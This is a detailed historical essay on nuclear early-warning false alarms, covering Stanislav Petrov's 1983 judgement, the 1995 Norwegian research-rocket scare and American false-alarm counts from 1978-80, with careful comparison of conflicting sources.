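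Petrov's best-known reason for judging the alarm false was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. His training taught him to expect a massive first strike, and the Sun Journal identifies the reported missiles as Minuteman IIs, which carried one warhead each. Five warheads could not have disarmed a country with hundreds of missile silos. The small number was excellent evidence against a massive first strike, and it did not depend on any of the equipment he was trying to check.

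The small number of missiles would have been much weaker evidence against a strike on the Soviet leadership, which might need only a handful of warheads. Soviet leaders had reason to fear such a strike because the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The CIA later described these missiles as able to destroy command bunkers after a flight of under ten minutes. But no Pershings had arrived yet, and a planner hoping to surprise the Kremlin would be unlikely to choose missiles in Montana, which would take half an hour to arrive and would launch in full view of the satellites. The argument was therefore sound for the alarm Petrov faced, though it could have been a disastrous mistake if the five missiles had appeared to come from a submarine just offshore.

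A small number of missiles fits an accidental or unauthorised launch at least as well as it fits a faulty sensor. Petrov considered such a launch and thought the American safeguards made it very unlikely. That judgement was reasonable, but the number of missiles did not support it.

Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and had gone into service with flaws, which Podvig's history confirms. Those flaws were a good reason to expect that many alarms would be false. But that reason applied equally to every alarm, so an officer who relied on it alone would also dismiss a real attack.

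Petrov gave the BBC a more specific reason for doubt. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system reported it, and he was suspicious that this one had passed them all so cleanly. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* puts the number of checks at more than 30. The designers presumably meant real missiles to pass the checks, so a clean pass was at best weak evidence of an error and may have been evidence of a real attack, though an engineer might well be suspicious of a perfect result from an imperfect machine.

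The operators watching images from the satellites' telescopes probably saw no missiles. BBC News reports that "satellite radar operators" had registered none, but that they were only a support service. The satellites carried telescopes and no radar, so BBC News probably meant the people watching the images. According to Podvig, each satellite had small telescopes that gave the operators a wide view of the Earth as an "auxiliary observation channel".

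The satellite images, in which operators saw no launches, were probably the best evidence Petrov had from the equipment. They came from the same satellite as the alarm, but people judged them, so an error in the computer's program would not have misled the operators. His crews had also watched American test launches and knew roughly what to look for. But the images were dim, and operators had to sit in a darkened room for two hours before they could use them. It is unknown how often they would have missed a real launch. Seeing no sign of five launches was also not five times as strong as evidence as seeing no sign of one, because the same poor view could have hidden them all.

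*32 years ago, this man saved the world* (The Times of Israel, 2015), which carries an Associated Press interview, lists the lack of radar confirmation among the factors in Petrov's decision. If he decided within five minutes, it should not have influenced him, because the warheads would still have been below the radars' horizon and the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack.

The Soviet Union had one radar that could in principle have detected a launch almost at once. Over-the-horizon radar bounces its signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and one such station in the Soviet Far East had been on duty since June 1982. But Votintsev admitted that these stations had very little chance of detecting single missiles or small groups, so the lack of a detection would also have been weak evidence of a false alarm. The ordinary radars provided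 very good evidence after about a quarter of an hour, but Petrov had made his decision long before then.

### September 1983 and the even odds

Events that year gave Petrov some reason to take an attack seriously. In March, President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a programme to build defences against ballistic missiles. The CIA study *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) reports that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, called Reagan insane and a liar. Soviet intelligence already had a programme, called RYAN, to look for signs of a surprise attack. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, an airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov told the Sun Journal that relations with the United States "couldn't have been any worse", but that anyone launching such an attack would have to be completely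 crazy.

Petrov later put the chance that the attack was real at 50-50, which is hard to defend as a calculation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system as new as Oko gave a false alarm of this kind once a year, that the chance of an American attack that year was as high as one in 50, and that one attack in 20 would have begun with only five missiles. The chance of a real alarm of this kind that year would then be 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 1,000, so false alarms would outnumber real ones by 1,000 to 1. Even if an attack were ten times more likely, the ratio would still be 100 to 1.

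The estimate also rests entirely on Petrov's memory. In the Sun Journal interview he said only that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure, which could mean even odds or much better. He gave the figure of 50-50 in the BBC interview, thirty years after the alarm, and again in two interviews from 2015. These three reports are not independent evidence, because they all come from him. They probably reflect how frightened he remembered being more than any odds he worked out at the time.

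If Petrov really thought the alarm was as likely to be real as false, his telephone call was bolder than it first appears. According to the Sun Journal, he reported a false alarm in a firm voice, so his superiors heard no hint of his doubts. He could have told them that the report was unconfirmed and left the decision to them.

### The inquiry and the logbook

Votintsev arrived at the station that night. Sobinov recalled that Votintsev listened, asked about some details and reproached nobody, and that he later described Petrov's actions as competent. Petrov also remembered being praised, according to Russia Matters. The Times of Israel, however, says that Petrov's commanding officer did not support him at the time, and that Votintsev later revealed the incident. Perhaps Votintsev stopped praising Petrov once the inquiry began.

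The investigators pressed Petrov on why he had not written down events as they happened. He had been holding the intercom and the telephone, which seems a fair excuse, but he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook.

Petrov believed that the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat for equipment that had gone into service too early. Gavrilin described a dispute in which the system's designers tried to blame the crews, which makes Petrov's belief plausible if the dispute concerned the same alarm. But Votintsev defended the crews, and the attempt to blame them seems to have failed. He was present when the head of the inquiry reported to Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, who accepted the findings without questions and took no action against anyone. The Sun Journal reports that assembly workers in Moldova were blamed, but it is not clear how their work could have caused a program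 to misread sunlight.

Petrov received no reward. He said in 2004 that if he had, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the fault, probably including the influential scientists who had designed the system. He denied that anyone had persecuted him, though some retellings say the authorities ruined his career. He kept working shifts at the station, left the military in 1984 for a technical job connected with satellites, and retired in 1993 to look after his sick wife. The Sun Journal reports that he was denied further promotion.

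### How far to trust the story

Sobinov confirms the main facts of Petrov's account, namely that Petrov was on duty, that the system falsely reported single missiles from the United States, and that Petrov told the command post the report was false. Sobinov also strengthens the case that the alarm happened in September, not in July as Votintsev said, because he remembers it as the occasion of his first meeting with Votintsev after taking command of the unit.

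Petrov is the source for the details about the siren, the computer's "highest" rating, the telescope operators' report and the reasons for his decision. His interviews differ on several points, and some of the differences may come from translators and reporters. Two sources for his account are the Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* and Shuster's *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (2017).

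| Detail | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Launches after the first | Four, in BBC News | Five, in The Christian Science Monitor |
| Petrov's nerves | "I was not sweating", in the Sun Journal | "Drenched in sweat", in the South China Morning Post |
| Fear of starting a world war | He had no time to think about it, in The Times of Israel | He did not want to be responsible for one, in Shuster |
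| Length of the inquiry | Six months, in Shuster | A year, in The Christian Science Monitor |

Most of these disagreements hardly matter, but the one about whether he feared starting a world war does. Both versions date from 2015. If that fear influenced him, he may have called the alarm false partly because confirming it might lead to war, not only because he thought it was false. That might still have been the right decision, but it would tell us less about how well he judged the evidence.

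Nobody can know, either, whether another officer would have decided differently. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders, and that "they were lucky it was me". But according to PBH Network's *Meet The Man Who Singlehandedly Prevented Nuclear Armageddon*, he said in an interview for a documentary about him that it could have been anyone. His knowledge of the software probably did help him.

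Petrov kept silent about the alarm for ten years, until Votintsev and the Russian press made it public in 1993. He received an award at the United Nations in 2006 and later the Dresden Peace Prize. In May 2007 he visited a former Minuteman launch control site in the United States, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Sobinov, who had defended him on the night of the alarm, dismissed the Western attention as political speculation meant to play up a Russian military threat. Petrov died in Fryazino, outside Moscow, on 19 May 2017, but his death was not widely known until September.

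## January 1995: a Norwegian research rocket alarms Russian radar

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket launched from Andøya, an island off northern Norway. Unlike the missiles that Petrov's computer had reported, the rocket was real, but it was carrying scientific instruments. For several minutes the crews could not rule out that an American submarine had fired it.

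### The rocket and its flight

The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII, 21 metres long, according to *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, a report in The Independent from early February 1995. American and Norwegian scientists were using it to study a stream of charged particles that flows from the upper atmosphere near the northern lights thousands of miles into space. A satellite instrument had discovered this "plasma fountain" about ten years earlier, according to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, and the scientists wanted to send instruments through the fountain's source.

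The scientists could not choose a launch time in advance because they needed the right kind of aurora. In *SCIFER-Ground-Based Observations*, Deehr describes how the lead scientist waited at Longyearbyen, on the Svalbard archipelago, watching the sky and the readings from magnetic instruments and satellites. The rocket launched at 6:24:48 Universal Time, almost 9:25 on a Wednesday morning in Moscow.

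| Time after launch | Moscow time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 09:25 | Launch from Andøya |
| 1 min 33 s | 09:26 | The fourth stage burns out |
| About 8 min | 09:33 | Russian officers conclude that the rocket is no threat |
| About 12 min | 09:37 | Highest point, about 1,453 km |
| 19 min 45 s | 09:45 | The scientists lose the rocket's signal |
| About 24 min | 09:49 | The payload comes down |

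The burnout time comes from RealClearHistory's *An Almost Nuclear War By Accident* (2018), and the eight-minute figure comes from *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997). If the eight minutes began at the first radar detection, the Russian decision came a minute or so later than the table shows.

NASA confirms that the rocket's payload crossed Svalbard and came down on the polar ice. Norway had predicted an impact at more than 85 degrees north, about 1,800 km from Andøya and some 600 km beyond Spitsbergen, Svalbard's main island. Many accounts wrongly say that the rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen.

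### Why it looked like a missile

The Olenegorsk radar station stands on the Kola Peninsula, about 730 km east of Andøya. According to Podvig's list of radar sites, one of its antennas points within five degrees of the Norwegian range. At that distance the curve of the Earth hides anything below about 40 km, so the crew could not see the launch. They had to estimate the launch point when the rocket was already high and still accelerating, and a launch from the island would have looked much like one from the sea nearby. American submarines patrolled those waters. Blair and colleagues point out that a single missile from one of them could have scattered eight warheads over Moscow within 15 minutes.

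The crews were used to rockets from Andøya. Norway had launched more than 600 from there, but none as big as this one. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), the flight's height and distance closely matched those of a Trident II, the main American submarine missile.

The rocket's altitude was a poor match. A missile travelling 1,800 km on the path that needs the least energy would rise to only about 400 km, and this rocket went more than three times as high. Such a steep climb made little sense for an ordinary strike, but it suited an attack that worried Russian planners, in which a single Trident would explode high above the atmosphere to blind the radars before the main attack.

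A nuclear explosion at that height would disrupt radar in two ways. Its gamma rays knock electrons out of the air below, which produces an electromagnetic pulse strong enough to damage electronics over a wide area. The explosion also leaves patches of electrically charged air that absorb and bend radio waves. The absorption grows roughly with the square of the wavelength, so the Olenegorsk radars, which used long waves of 1.5 to 2 metres, were especially vulnerable. Missiles arriving behind such a patch might go undetected for several minutes. Such an attack could begin with a single missile, so Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve many missiles did not apply in 1995.

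As its stages separated, the rocket also looked like several missiles to the radar crews, and one of President Boris Yeltsin's commanders reportedly mistook the falling parts for extra warheads. The first two stages fell within about 14 km of the launcher and probably never rose high enough for the Olenegorsk radar to detect them. The extra objects were more likely the third stage, which fell into the sea about 460 km to the north, and the fourth stage.

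After the last motor burned out, only gravity shaped the rocket's path, and each new radar measurement narrowed down where it would land. Working out the landing point may have taken longer than it should have because the older Olenegorsk radar could sweep its beam from side to side but not up and down. An officer later told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen and that no extraordinary action was needed.

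The rocket's course away from Russia ruled out a strike on Moscow, but it was weaker evidence against an explosion meant to blind Russian radar. The electromagnetic pulse from an explosion 400 km up reaches the horizon, about 2,200 km away, and the rocket was well within that distance of Olenegorsk when it passed through that height. This explanation became less and less likely as the rocket continued north without exploding and no missiles followed it.

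### Where Norway's notice went

Norway had announced the launch five weeks earlier. On 21 December 1994, its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo that scientists would launch three rockets from Andøya, including a four-stage Black Brant XII. The letter gave the launcher's coordinates and the area where each stage would fall. The launch could take place between 5 a.m. and noon on any day from 15 January to 10 February, a total of 189 hours over 27 days.

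The letter did not mention how high the rocket would go or that it was larger than any previously launched from Andøya. The ministry addressed the warning about falling stages to "seagoing traffic", asked the embassies to inform their national authorities, and said no reply was necessary. Norway therefore had no way of knowing whether the Russian military had received the information.

The usual explanation is that the letter reached the Russian foreign ministry and went no further. An unnamed Russian general complained afterwards that officials there had taken the reference to shipping literally, so sailors knew about the launch but the military did not. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, also says the notice was lost in the Russian bureaucracy before it reached the missile force's command centre. But the letter may have arrived and been filed as another routine launch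 from Andøya by someone who didn't notice how large the rocket was.

No published document shows whether the letter was held up in the foreign ministry or someone in the military filed it as routine. A direct line to the military would have addressed the first problem, while the second required Norway to describe the rocket better.

If the radar crews had had the letter, they could have compared the track with the announced course and known to expect four stages. Some doubt would have remained, since an attacker could use an announced launch to conceal a missile. But the crews would have had a good explanation for a large rocket climbing steeply northwards from Andøya, which they lacked in the first minutes.

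### The alert in Moscow

Podvig (2005) points out in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* that Russia has never officially disclosed what happened after the radar crews raised the alarm. The fullest collection of accounts is Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). In one account, Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, writes that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically passed the warning up to the Cheget, the president's "nuclear briefcase". Sokov had left the foreign ministry in 1992, so he did not witness these events.

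The Cheget is a portable terminal that connects its holder to the nuclear command system. In 1995 Yeltsin, the defence minister, Pavel Grachev, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, each had one. David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* reported in 1998 that the alert set off all three. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* describes the Cheget as a briefcase holding the launch codes, but according to Blair and colleagues the military had physical control of the codes.

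On 26 January Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time the day before. He said he had instantly contacted the defence minister and the generals he needed, and that together they had followed the rocket "from beginning to end". He did not say that anyone had advised him to launch missiles, or that he had considered it.

Russian news agencies had already picked up the story. Interfax issued a false first report, withdrew it within an hour and blamed a senior military source. By then people had rushed to buy dollars, and a Norwegian bank telephoned the head of the Andøya range to ask whether he was responsible for the rise in the currency. On 27 January the newspaper *Kommersant* was analysing Yeltsin's motives. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation is therefore wrong that the Russian news did not report the incident for a week.

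Accounts also conflict on when the alarm ended. Blair and colleagues say it ended after eight minutes, a Russian newspaper wrote in 2020 that the crisis lasted about half an hour, and the Jamestown Foundation says the alarm ended only when the rocket came down. All three may be roughly right. Officers could have decided after eight minutes that the rocket was harmless and kept tracking it for the rest of its flight, which would also fit Yeltsin's description.

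The accounts of what the nuclear forces did are harder to reconcile. Hoffman wrote that the forces went on heightened alert throughout. Smithsonian magazine reported that submarine commanders were ordered to prepare for a nuclear response, a claim that seems to come from a history page that EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, published in 2012. But Sokov wrote in 1997 that the alert had reportedly not even reached the launch crews at the missile bases. His account is also second-hand, as "reportedly" indicates, but he wrote it much closer to the events than EUCOM did.

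### Did Yeltsin face a decision?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the alarm "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" in a 1999 book. He argued that it was the first time any leader had opened a nuclear briefcase believing that a threat might be real, while having the ability to order a launch at once.

The timetable partly supports his view. Blair and colleagues estimate that Russia had under 15 minutes to detect an attack from a nearby submarine, decide what to do and send out the order. Eight minutes of doubt would have used up more than half of that time. Their article includes a minute-by-minute timeline that starts with the real launch, switches to an invented Russian order to fire, and ends with the destruction of Washington. The timeline effectively shows how quickly a mistake could spread, but it is not evidence that Yeltsin was about to make one.

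Later accounts make stronger claims on less evidence. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control advocate, wrote in 2013 that "we believe" Yeltsin's senior officers told him he had to launch. A 2018 Russian newspaper article reported that Yeltsin was given the option to retaliate and declined to hurry. Neither account cites a named witness in the extracts that Russia Matters reproduces.

Podvig thinks later accounts have exaggerated the danger. In a 2020 interview with Russia Matters, he rated the alarm at about 3 out of 10. He thought it had probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army but was very unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. People who knew the system had assured him at the time that the incident was not serious. In his 2005 memo, however, he had written that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command.

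He also finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Several people had a motive. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's image as a military power, and *Kommersant* suggested that Yeltsin was reminding the West of his nuclear weapons. *Izvestia* reported in 1997 that the alarm had given missile-defence officers a chance to show Yeltsin how important they were, at a time when the Strategic Missile Forces wanted to take over their command.

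But these are equally good motives for publicising a real alert. The staging theory also requires that Yeltsin was mistaken or lying when he said on 26 January that he had used the briefcase the day before. That is possible, but a motive alone is not enough evidence for it.

Podvig's argument about procedure does not depend on where the briefcase was. He told Russia Matters that Russia had not designed its system to launch anything in response to a single missile, and that the standard practice was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a study of the Russian arsenal, likewise describes virtually any use of these weapons as following a serious international crisis. Russia had no such crisis with the United States in January 1995. Blair and colleagues say Russia was much readier to launch on warning and its leaders regularly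 practised doing so, but they too expected the milder political climate to make leaders question a report of an attack.

The Russian officials who played down the alarm had their own interests. Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran a defence ministry research institute, said he saw no danger, "none at all". Alexander Pikayev, a Russian specialist on nuclear weapons, argued in Frontline's *alexander pikayev* that the alarm showed the system was efficient, because the information reached the national leaders and Yeltsin was able to use his briefcase. Pikayev's account supports Podvig's on the danger but contradicts it on the briefcase.

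Most likely, the warning reached the Cheget on 25 January and Yeltsin used the device to talk to his generals while they followed the rocket. That would mean he took part in the alert. Showing that he faced a decision would require evidence that someone presented the rocket to him as an attack and asked for an answer, and no first-hand account of that has appeared.

The alarm was also used as evidence about whether Russia had a "dead hand" that would launch missiles automatically on receiving a warning. In a memo summarised in PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, Sokov concluded that no such system existed, since the 1995 warning had not led to a launch. This is good evidence against a system that fires on warning alone. However, most descriptions of the Soviet dead hand have it waiting for nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the leadership. Neither happened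 in 1995, so the alarm provides little evidence about whether that kind of system existed.

### The decline and rebuilding of Russian warning

Blair and colleagues described the alarm alongside many signs that Russia's nuclear forces were deteriorating. Power companies cut off nuclear installations over unpaid bills. Thieves seeking copper disrupted communications at nuclear sites seven times in the autumn of 1996, and control equipment sometimes switched into combat mode for no apparent reason. Only a third of the modern warning radars worked, and at least two of the nine positions in the satellite network were empty.

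Podvig's list of launches and estimated lifetimes suggests that the decay seen in 1997 did not cause the alarm two years earlier. On 25 January 1995 all nine places in the elliptical orbits had a working satellite, and four more satellites were in geostationary orbit. The radar at Skrunda in Latvia, which covered the North Atlantic, did not close until August 1998. The part of the network facing Norway was about as complete as it had ever been, and the crews detected the rocket promptly.

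The satellites were less useful here. The Oko type still covered only the American missile fields, and the newer look-down type was experimental. They could have shown Moscow that no ICBMs were following, but not where this rocket had come from. In practice, Russia had only radar to detect a launch off Norway.

The worst losses came later, when three satellites stopped working on 10 May 2001, the day of a fire at their control station. Podvig reported that by 2005 Russia had three satellites, but needed five for reliable minimum coverage and ten for a full network. It also had three modern large phased-array radars, including one in Azerbaijan and one in Belarus.

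Podvig nevertheless opposed foreign help to repair the system. He argued that a gradual loss of coverage was not especially dangerous, because the Russian military knew at every stage what it could no longer detect and could rely less on launching quickly. New equipment, he argued, would complicate the system further and give commanders more confidence in it. He thought Russia needed help adapting its procedures to the sensors it still had.

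This makes sense if the main worry is a leader who trusts a false report. It fits the Norwegian rocket less well, because the radar's report was accurate and the crews had too little information. A satellite able to pick out the plume against the Earth could have shown that the rocket came from an island with a well-known rocket range. Podvig's advice would still have reduced the danger in a different way, because eight minutes of uncertainty are less dangerous for a country that does not plan to launch within 15 minutes.

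In 2002 Podvig thought Russia would probably never rebuild the system, but it has since rebuilt much of it. New Voronezh radars on Russian soil have replaced many of those it lost when the Soviet Union broke up. The first, near St Petersburg, faces north-west and began trial operation in 2006. Replacing the satellites took longer. The last of the old ones failed around the start of 2015, and Russia had none until it launched the first of a new generation that November. The new satellites are designed to detect missiles against the background of the Earth, including those launched from submarines.

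### Launch notices and shared data

Since 1988, an agreement had required the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of ICBM and SLBM launches. It did not apply to the Norwegian launch because a research rocket was neither type of missile and Norway was not a party. Notices under the agreement also travel between dedicated centres in the two governments, and the Russian centre belongs to the defence ministry. Norway's letter had to reach that ministry through an embassy and another ministry.

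The scientists proposed launching a second rocket in January 1998, then postponed it for a year, according to *The CAPER Project*, a report on the follow-up. In his memo about this launch, Sokov judged that Norway could safely go ahead, that advance notice would improve matters further, and that governments could create rules for certain civilian launches to prevent similar incidents. The Jamestown Foundation records that Norway again notified Russia before a later research launch.

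The United States and Russia also planned to share what their sensors detected. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would work together with warning data from each. If one country's sensors indicated a launch, officers from the other could help show that no attack was under way. That December the two governments agreed to run a wider system of launch notices through the centre. The centre never opened. The governments argued over taxes and legal liability, and relations had deteriorated by the time they might have settled these questions.

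Podvig thought such a centre would probably have helped in January 1995, and this seems right. American satellites could detect a rocket plume anywhere in the region, and the Americans knew about the launch because their own scientists were taking part. Podvig was less sure that a centre would help in a serious crisis, when each country would have reason to doubt the other's data. Moscow would have reason to doubt an American officer's assurance that no missiles were coming, because the officer would say the same thing during an attack.

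In 2026 the arrangements are more limited than planners intended in 2000. The New START treaty, which also required notice of missile launches, expired in February. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it promised to keep giving notice under the separate 1988 agreement, which appears to still be in force. The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct also remains. More than 140 countries, including the United States, Russia and Norway, have signed it, making a political but not legally binding promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets.

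The Hague Code has mattered more at Andøya since September 2026, when the German company Isar Aerospace made the first successful orbital launch from the island, with a rocket considerably larger than the Black Brant. The code covers space launches like that one but does not expressly cover research rockets. For those, Russia may still depend on a letter from Norway reaching the right officials.

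## How many false alarms there were, and how they became known

The Norwegian rocket is known outside Russia in large part because Yeltsin spoke about it the day after it flew. Other alarms stayed secret for decades, and some are probably still secret. The only official statistics count conference calls in the American system in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and most of those calls had nothing to do with an attack.

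### The American counts

Hart and Goldwater divided missile display conferences, the lowest kind of formal call, into two groups.

| Period | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats to North America |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

All 3,703 routine conferences followed either a physical event that a sensor had detected or a change to the sensors themselves. False data from faulty computers was a separate category, and the senators had no count of it.

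In early 1980 officers were holding routine conferences at nearly three times the previous year's rate, and conferences on possible threats at nearly twice the rate. Marsh gives three reasons why these rates could have risen without the system getting worse: operators had to keep calibrating and testing new, more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference. NORAD also used Soviet test launches for practice, so it evaluated even those it expected from intelligence reports. By 1985, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), the NMCC started a display conference whenever NORAD's sensors detected a launch. More Soviet tests could therefore raise the number of conferences even when every sensor was working properly.

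The later figures are harder to interpret. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports between 43 and 255 display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. These must be only the conferences on possible threats, since the total for 1979 alone was more than 1,600. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, published a figure of 20,784 "false indications" of missile attack for 1977 to 1984, more than 5 per cent of which needed a second look. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010), a Spanish-language article, gives 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack for the same eight years.

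The figures of 20,784 and 1,152 almost certainly come from the same data, because the second is 5.5 per cent of the first. The larger figure averages about 2,600 a year, between the number of routine conferences in 1979 and the rate in early 1980. The smaller averages 144 a year, well within Barrett and colleagues' range for possible threats. So the 20,784 "false indications" were probably routine conferences, called over events that nobody had taken for an attack.

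The conferences continued after the published series stops in 1984. The magazine described them as normal practice in February 1985, and GAO told Congress that year that "false events" were continuing. Barrett and colleagues needed as many years of data as they could get, but they had none after 1983 and called the public record limited. They do not explain the gap. Most likely the military stopped releasing the numbers, perhaps because critics were counting the conferences as false alarms, though that motive is a guess.

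### What counts as a false alarm

The total for the eighteen months that Hart and Goldwater covered can be almost anything, depending on the definition.

| What counts as a false alarm | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Any missile display conference | 3,850 |
| Any display conference on a possible threat | 147 |
| False data from a fault or a test, passed on as real | At least 6 |
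| Any alarm that set off protective action or reached national leaders (a near miss) | At least 4 |
| Any threat assessment conference | 4 or 5 |
| Any missile attack conference | 0 |

If a false alarm is a report of an attack when none is under way, 3,850 is far too high, because it includes calls that were not about an attack, such as those about a recently repositioned satellite. Even 147 is probably too high, because it may include Soviet tests that the sensors detected correctly and that officers needed a few minutes to judge harmless.

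The narrower definitions leave out cases that most people would want to include. The six cases of false data are the simulated attack of November 1979, the two test errors of March 1980 and the three alarms from the faulty multiplexer. They exclude a case in which a radar misclassified a falling rocket body as a missile, because the object was real. The three multiplexer alarms could also arguably be counted as one that recurred twice.

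Researchers at the time also disagreed about what counted as a false alarm. Sennott and Crissey counted every conference on a possible threat and found that the number was rising. Marsh used NORAD's narrower definition and counted six from 1978 to 1980. She warned that the difference might affect their conclusions, and it surely did, since they counted dozens of alarms a year and she counted about two.

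None of the definitions in the table covers a sensor that stops sending data. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Bruce Blair, write that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. A radar failure that would normally be a maintenance problem would therefore have been a false alarm in a crisis.

### The lesser-known alarms

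At 4:42 p.m. on 21 June 1978, the NMCC called a threat assessment conference over a report from the North Dakota radar that tracked ICBMs near the end of their flight. The conference ended seven minutes later because NORAD had found a computer error in the radar's system. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Brzezinski that an attack had been very unlikely from the beginning because this radar came so late in the warning sequence. A real ICBM would have had to pass the satellites and BMEWS undetected before it appeared over North Dakota. Odom added that this was the third such conference that year, but he did not describe the other two.

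The same radar reported a track with "high confidence" in the late summer or early autumn of 1979. The track was accurate, but the object was falling out of orbit. A few weeks later, on 3 October, an error at the radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon led to Odom's "chilling" call at four in the morning.

Such mistakes are easy to make because a radar measures only an object's position and speed. A computer then projects the path forward to an impact point and back to a launch point. An object falling out of orbit has an impact point, and projecting its path backwards also produces a launch point, although nobody launched anything from there. Odom took some comfort in knowing that the White House switchboard could have put Brzezinski and Carter on the line instantly. But they would have had, he wrote, "only the uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made".

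On the evening of 14 March 1980, the date of Hartinger's letter about "stringent safeguards", the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Such launches were not unusual, but one missile had an unusual "threat fan", the range of places a missile might hit, judging by its direction and trajectory so far. The fan is widest early in the flight, when nobody can yet tell how long the motors will burn. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that this one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

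The NMCC called a threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m. and ended it five minutes later, when it became clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. SAC had already changed its readiness two minutes before the conference, and the president's airborne command post began to roll just as the conference started. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference, but after listening to it he judged them prudent. The threat fan extended beyond the missiles' range. Hart and Goldwater identify the missiles as SS-N-6s, which could fly about 3,000 km at most, and Oregon is roughly twice that far from the Kurils. The officers may not have known the missile type in the first minutes.

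The accounts of this alarm differ in small ways. Hart and Goldwater date it to 15 March, probably because it was already past 2:30 a.m. on the 15th in Universal Time. They count four missiles, while Odom counts two, perhaps because he meant only those discussed on the call. GAO blames the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon, but it seems to confuse this alarm with the October one. A missile flying from the Kurils to Kamchatka stays on the far side of the Pacific, well below that radar's horizon.

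The last of the lesser alarms came on 28 May 1980. When the National Security Archive published its first document collection in 2012, it described this event as previously unknown and still classified in its details. A fuller text of the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June 1980 has since supplied the details. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by BMEWS, in the same few seconds that the backup post's display showed 9,000. Nobody took any action, but NORAD began a technical investigation of the faulty equipment, six days before the first large alarm.

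### The disagreement about 6 June

Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980: those over the Mount Hebo report, the simulated attack, the Soviet test launches and the alarm of 3 June. GAO lists the same four and adds one on 6 June.

Records from the time support the senators. A White House memorandum from the day of the alarm describes it as contained below the level of a threat assessment conference. Brown's memorandum of the following day and NORAD's own chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*, mention only a missile display conference. GAO's mistake, made eleven months later, is surprising because its auditors had compared their data with the Senate and Air Force reports. They may have assumed that an alarm serious enough to send bomber crews to their aircraft must have reached the higher level.

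The level of the conference did not reliably indicate what the forces did, so that assumption, though reasonable, would have been wrong. The alarm of 3 October 1979 led to a threat assessment conference, but Odom mentions no aircraft or crews moving. The alarm of 6 June 1980 led only to a display conference, but the bomber crews started their engines. The senators' four conferences and the four clear near misses are therefore not the same four alarms.

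Barrett and colleagues' figures also conflict with the other records. They report zero or two threat assessment conferences in every year from 1977 to 1983, but Odom had counted three by June 1978. Odom's number is probably more reliable, because he was writing on the day of the third conference, in a note that a superior had requested.

### How each alarm became public

| Alarm | How it first became public | Delay |
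|---|---|---|
| 21 June 1978 | The Carter Library released Odom's note in 2013 | 35 years |
| 3 October 1979 | The Senate report of October 1980 | 1 year |
| 9 November 1979 | A leak to the press | 2 days |
| 14 March 1980 | The Senate report of October 1980 | 7 months |
| 28 May 1980 | Documents published in 2012 | 32 years |
| 3 June 1980 | A story in the *Washington Post* | 3 days |
| 26 September 1983 | General Votintsev's recollections in 1993 | 10 years |
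| 25 January 1995 | News agencies, then Yeltsin's remark | Hours |

The two American alarms that reached the newspapers within days had each launched aircraft or sent many crews running to their planes, which is hard to keep secret. The alarms of June 1978 and May 1980 went no further than a few people talking on the telephone or looking at a screen, and they stayed secret for more than thirty years.

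Early press reports were not always accurate. After the November alarm, the *New York Times* reported, citing sources, that the warning had been too minor for anyone to notify top officials, although the NMCC had called a threat assessment conference within minutes. The *Post* published its story about the 3 June alarm on 6 June, the day of the second alarm. The next day, Brown wrote to Carter that the government would be "brutally honest internally" but would pursue its repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

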